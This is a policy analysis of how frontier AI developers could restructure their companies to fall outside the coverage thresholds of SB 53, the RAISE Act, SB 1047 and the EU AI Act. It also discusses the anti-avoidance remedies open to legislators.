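- in designing their corporate structure, the companies had taken steps to limit or avoid liability purposely and unreasonably;
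- as a result, the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages, or an injunction.

Suppose a laboratory set up a subsidiary with only $5 million in assets, and the subsidiary trained a model using $200 million of computing power. For a first violation that hurt someone or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of that computing power, or $20 million, which the subsidiary could not have paid. The state could have collected the full amount from the laboratory, but only if the attorney general showed that the laboratory had set up the subsidiary to avoid liability and that doing so was unreasonable.

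The clause determined who paid for a violation, not which companies had to write a safety protocol. SB 53 has no equivalent clause.

*Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), a section of the RAISE Act that takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to disclose their owners. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did so in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list covers only holders of 50% or more. A developer that goes public may therefore have to disclose much less about its large investors.

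The EU counts related companies when it decides whether a firm is small enough for lighter treatment. Its standard definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise, from a 2003 Commission recommendation, has three categories:

| Relationship with another company | How much of the other company counts |
|---|---|
| Autonomous: less than 25% of capital and voting rights | None |
| Partner: 25% or more, without control | A share in proportion to the stake |
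| Linked: a majority of votes, or a dominant influence through a contract, for example | All of it |

A maker of hiring tools with 300 employees and €60 million in turnover would be too large to be an SME. If its owners divided it into three companies with 100 employees each, under one holding company, none of the three would be an SME either, because they are linked and each would still count as having at least 300 employees.

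### Separating training from sales

A frontier laboratory could split itself up in a more elaborate way. Suppose it has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earns $900 million a year selling access to it. Its founders move the researchers and the training work into one company and the customers into another. The sales company still earns $900 million a year and pays the training company $450 million a year for the model.

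At first the founders control both companies. The training company is a frontier developer because it trained the model. Its own revenue is $450 million, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act also count the sales company's revenue, which brings the total far above $500 million. The training company therefore has to publish a framework and submit risk summaries, as the laboratory did before it was divided. Neither act specifies whether payments between affiliates count twice, but the total is above the threshold either way.

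The founders then sell the sales company to unrelated investors, and only a long-term contract connects the two businesses. The training company now has $450 million in revenue and no affiliates, so it moves to the lower tier. The sales company has $900 million in revenue but has never trained a frontier model, so it isn't a frontier developer. Although the same people are still training the same model for the same customers, neither company has to write a safety framework.

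The change might take a year to have an effect because both acts use revenue from the preceding calendar year. Neither act specifies whether that includes the revenue of a company that has since stopped being an affiliate.

California could respond that the sales company controls the training company through the contract, for instance because the sales company can veto training plans or is the only customer. SB 53 does not define control, but its definition of an affiliate resembles the one in US securities regulations, which define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies through shares, a contract or other means. A court might use that definition, but an ordinary supply contract would probably not meet it.

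New York could also argue that the two companies are a single developer with $900 million in sales, if they were following a common plan. The New York State Senate defined a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", and a frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model. SB 53's definitions don't include "person". SB 1047 used nearly the same wording as New York, so it would have allowed the same argument.

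The ownership statement is of limited use here. As long as the founders control both companies, the training company has to name them as owners but doesn't have to list their other businesses. After the sale, it is no longer a large frontier developer and files nothing. Its name would then disappear from the state's published list, which might at least prompt someone to ask why.

| Rule | Founders control both companies | Independent companies with a contract |
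|---|---|---|
| SB 53's affiliate test | Training company stays in the upper tier | Lower tier, unless the contract amounts to control |
| RAISE Act | Training company stays in the upper tier | Lower tier, unless the companies are acting in concert or the contract amounts to control |
| SB 1047's test of training cost | Training company has full duties | Training company has full duties |
| SB 1047's clause on corporate formalities | Sales company may share liability if both conditions are true | Probably doesn't apply, because the companies are not affiliated |
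| EU AI Act | Provider has full systemic-risk duties | Provider has full systemic-risk duties |

In the EU, if one company trains a model and another sells it, the provider is the company whose name the model is sold under, regardless of either company's size. A sales company that uses its own name therefore can't escape the provider's obligations by leaving the training to someone else.

The company split that escapes SB 53 is also the expensive one, because the founders would have to give up half their revenue and hand their customers to unrelated owners. They would be unlikely to do that just to avoid having a framework, which most leading developers had written before the law required one. A company that separated training from sales for business reasons could still end up in the lower tier unintentionally.

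In that case the reduced duties would be an unintended result of the law's wording. The legislature could prevent this by counting the revenue that anyone earns from a developer's models, or by adding a test based on training costs.

### Large minority stakes

Many AI laboratories depend on money from much larger companies. *FTC Issues Staff Report on AI Partnerships & Investments Study* (FTC, 2025), from the US competition regulator, describes a study of partnerships between the largest cloud providers and AI developers. Such deals can give a cloud company shares in the developer, part of its revenue and some say in its decisions, without giving it a majority of the votes.

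Suppose a technology company with $100 billion in revenue buys 40% of a frontier laboratory with $100 million in revenue. If the stake amounts to control, the laboratory's revenue under SB 53 is $100.1 billion. Otherwise, it is $100 million and the laboratory is in the lower tier. Neither state sets a percentage at which control begins.

Whether an investor with 40% of a laboratory controls it would probably depend on who else owns shares and what rights come with the stake. The investor probably has control if it appoints most of the board, and probably doesn't if its shares carry no votes, unless a contract gives it similar power. A laboratory might honestly not know which tier it is in, and its investor might have good commercial reasons for wanting to stay below the threshold for control.

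Other laws are more definite. In American banking law, a company that can vote 25% of any class of a bank's voting shares controls the bank, and regulators can find that a company with a smaller share also has control if it has enough influence. The EU's partner rule is more gradual. If an investor with 10,000 employees owns 30% of a small AI firm, 3,000 of those employees count towards the firm's size, so the firm is not an SME. The recommendation makes exceptions for some investors, including venture capital funds and universities, as long as they don't control the firm.

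However, the EU's proportional method would work poorly for SB 53. Thirty per cent of $100 billion is $30 billion, so almost any laboratory with a large corporate investor would be in the upper tier. That might be sensible if the purpose is to identify well-resourced developers, but it would be less sensible for a laboratory whose investor refuses to give it more money.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

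Some proposals would avoid part of this problem by changing what brings a developer under the law. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the large companies that develop frontier models, regardless of how much compute any one model took. Its sample clause covers anyone who spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

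One of their reasons is that nobody can define training compute precisely. A developer may restart a failed run, generate artificial training data with another model or keep training a model after release. Lawmakers have to decide whether each of these counts, and a developer near the threshold has an incentive to choose whichever answer keeps it under the threshold. Training compute also does not capture improvements from giving a model more time on each question. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold.

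They also argue that some risks belong to the company as a whole. A spy among the staff might sabotage a safety system, or a thief might steal a training method more valuable than any single model. Several small models working together might be dangerous even if each is below the threshold.

SB 53 already regulates partly at the level of the company. A developer falls under the law because of its model, but its framework must also cover company-wide matters such as internal governance. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this kind of mixture a possible "intermediate step" towards a trigger based on the company.

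A spending test would have covered the laboratory that separated training from sales, because the cost of research stays with the company that does it. But the laboratory's founders could split the research itself. A laboratory that spends $1.2 billion a year could put $600 million into each of two companies, so that neither reaches $1 billion.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already has ways to deal with such schemes. Courts can "pierce the veil" of a company, making its owners answer for its debts when they have abused its separate status. In bankruptcy, a court can pool the assets and debts of related companies. Labour law can treat two businesses as one employer if they share management, operations and ownership. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that only a handful of companies work at the frontier, so an attempt to evade the law would be particularly obvious.

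That is convincing for two research companies under the same owners, but less so for independent companies linked by a contract. Nvidia announced the Groq deal publicly, yet the Justice Department may still be unable to prove that it worked as a merger. Courts also apply most of these doctrines case by case, often only after something has gone wrong, so the doctrines would be more useful for recovering money after a disaster than for obtaining a safety framework beforehand.

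Each possible test gives developers a different way to stay outside the law:

| What brings a developer under the law | A way to stay outside |
|---|---|
| Training compute | Stop the run early, or train a smaller model on a larger one's output |
| Revenue | Separate the sales business from the training business |
| Research spending | Divide the research among several companies |
| Dangerous capabilities | Avoid testing for them |

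Ball and Ramakrishnan think it is unwise to base a law's coverage on dangerous capabilities, because it is still unclear and disputed which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them. They add that such a test would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would bring new duties. The Center for Data Innovation nevertheless wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop and update a definition based on capabilities. Such a definition could work if an outside body did the testing, but it would be a poor basis for a law that relied on developers to test their own models.

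A spending test would also miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply, and no anti-avoidance rule can close that gap. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach may not be adequate if such models spread. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the final report of the state's working group, describes all thresholds as imperfect, because most risks vary continuously while a threshold divides companies into two groups. It recommends making thresholds easy to update.

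Lawfare has published a proposal for a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that sets legally binding rules under a government agency's supervision. All frontier developers would have to follow the rules, so none could avoid them by declining to join. The body could also revise its rules faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But someone would still have to define a frontier developer, and a company just outside the definition would have no more duties than it has now.

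### The cost to honest companies

A legislature could stop most of these schemes with a broad clause disregarding any corporate structure that reduced a company's duties. The objection is that companies reorganise for many legitimate reasons, and the clause would leave them unsure which rules applied to them.

Suppose a frontier laboratory turns its drug-discovery team into a separate company so that pharmaceutical investors can buy shares in it. The new company trains its own large model, rents computers from the laboratory and employs some of the same scientists. The laboratory keeps 20% of the shares. The new company may have a large developer's duties from its first day if the two companies are acting in concert, or only the basic duties if they aren't. Its lawyers could not be sure which duties applied until a court had considered a similar case, so they would probably advise it to comply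 with everything or to cut useful ties with the laboratory.

A fixed ownership percentage would be clear to companies, but investors could buy 24.9% instead of 25% to stay below it. A general test of control is harder to work around but also harder to predict. California's Department of Technology must consider predictability, so it may hesitate to recommend a very broad test.

SB 1047's clause protected honest companies reasonably well. A laboratory that separated its drug business for the sake of investors would not have done so to avoid liability, and one that left the new company with enough money or insurance to pay penalties would not have kept the state from collecting them. But the clause required the attorney general to prove the company's purpose. Few companies write down that they are creating a subsidiary to escape a penalty, and a competent lawyer can usually offer another reason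 for it.

The legislature could write a size test that ignores why a company restructured. The test could count all revenue from selling a developer's models, whoever owns the business that sells them. A laboratory that separated training from sales would then stay in the upper tier, and nobody would have to accuse its founders of trying to avoid the rules. The training company would need its customers' sales figures, which it could require in its contracts. A drug company that trained its own model and sold none of the laboratory's would know that the laboratory's sales did not count toward its own total, unless one company controlled the other.
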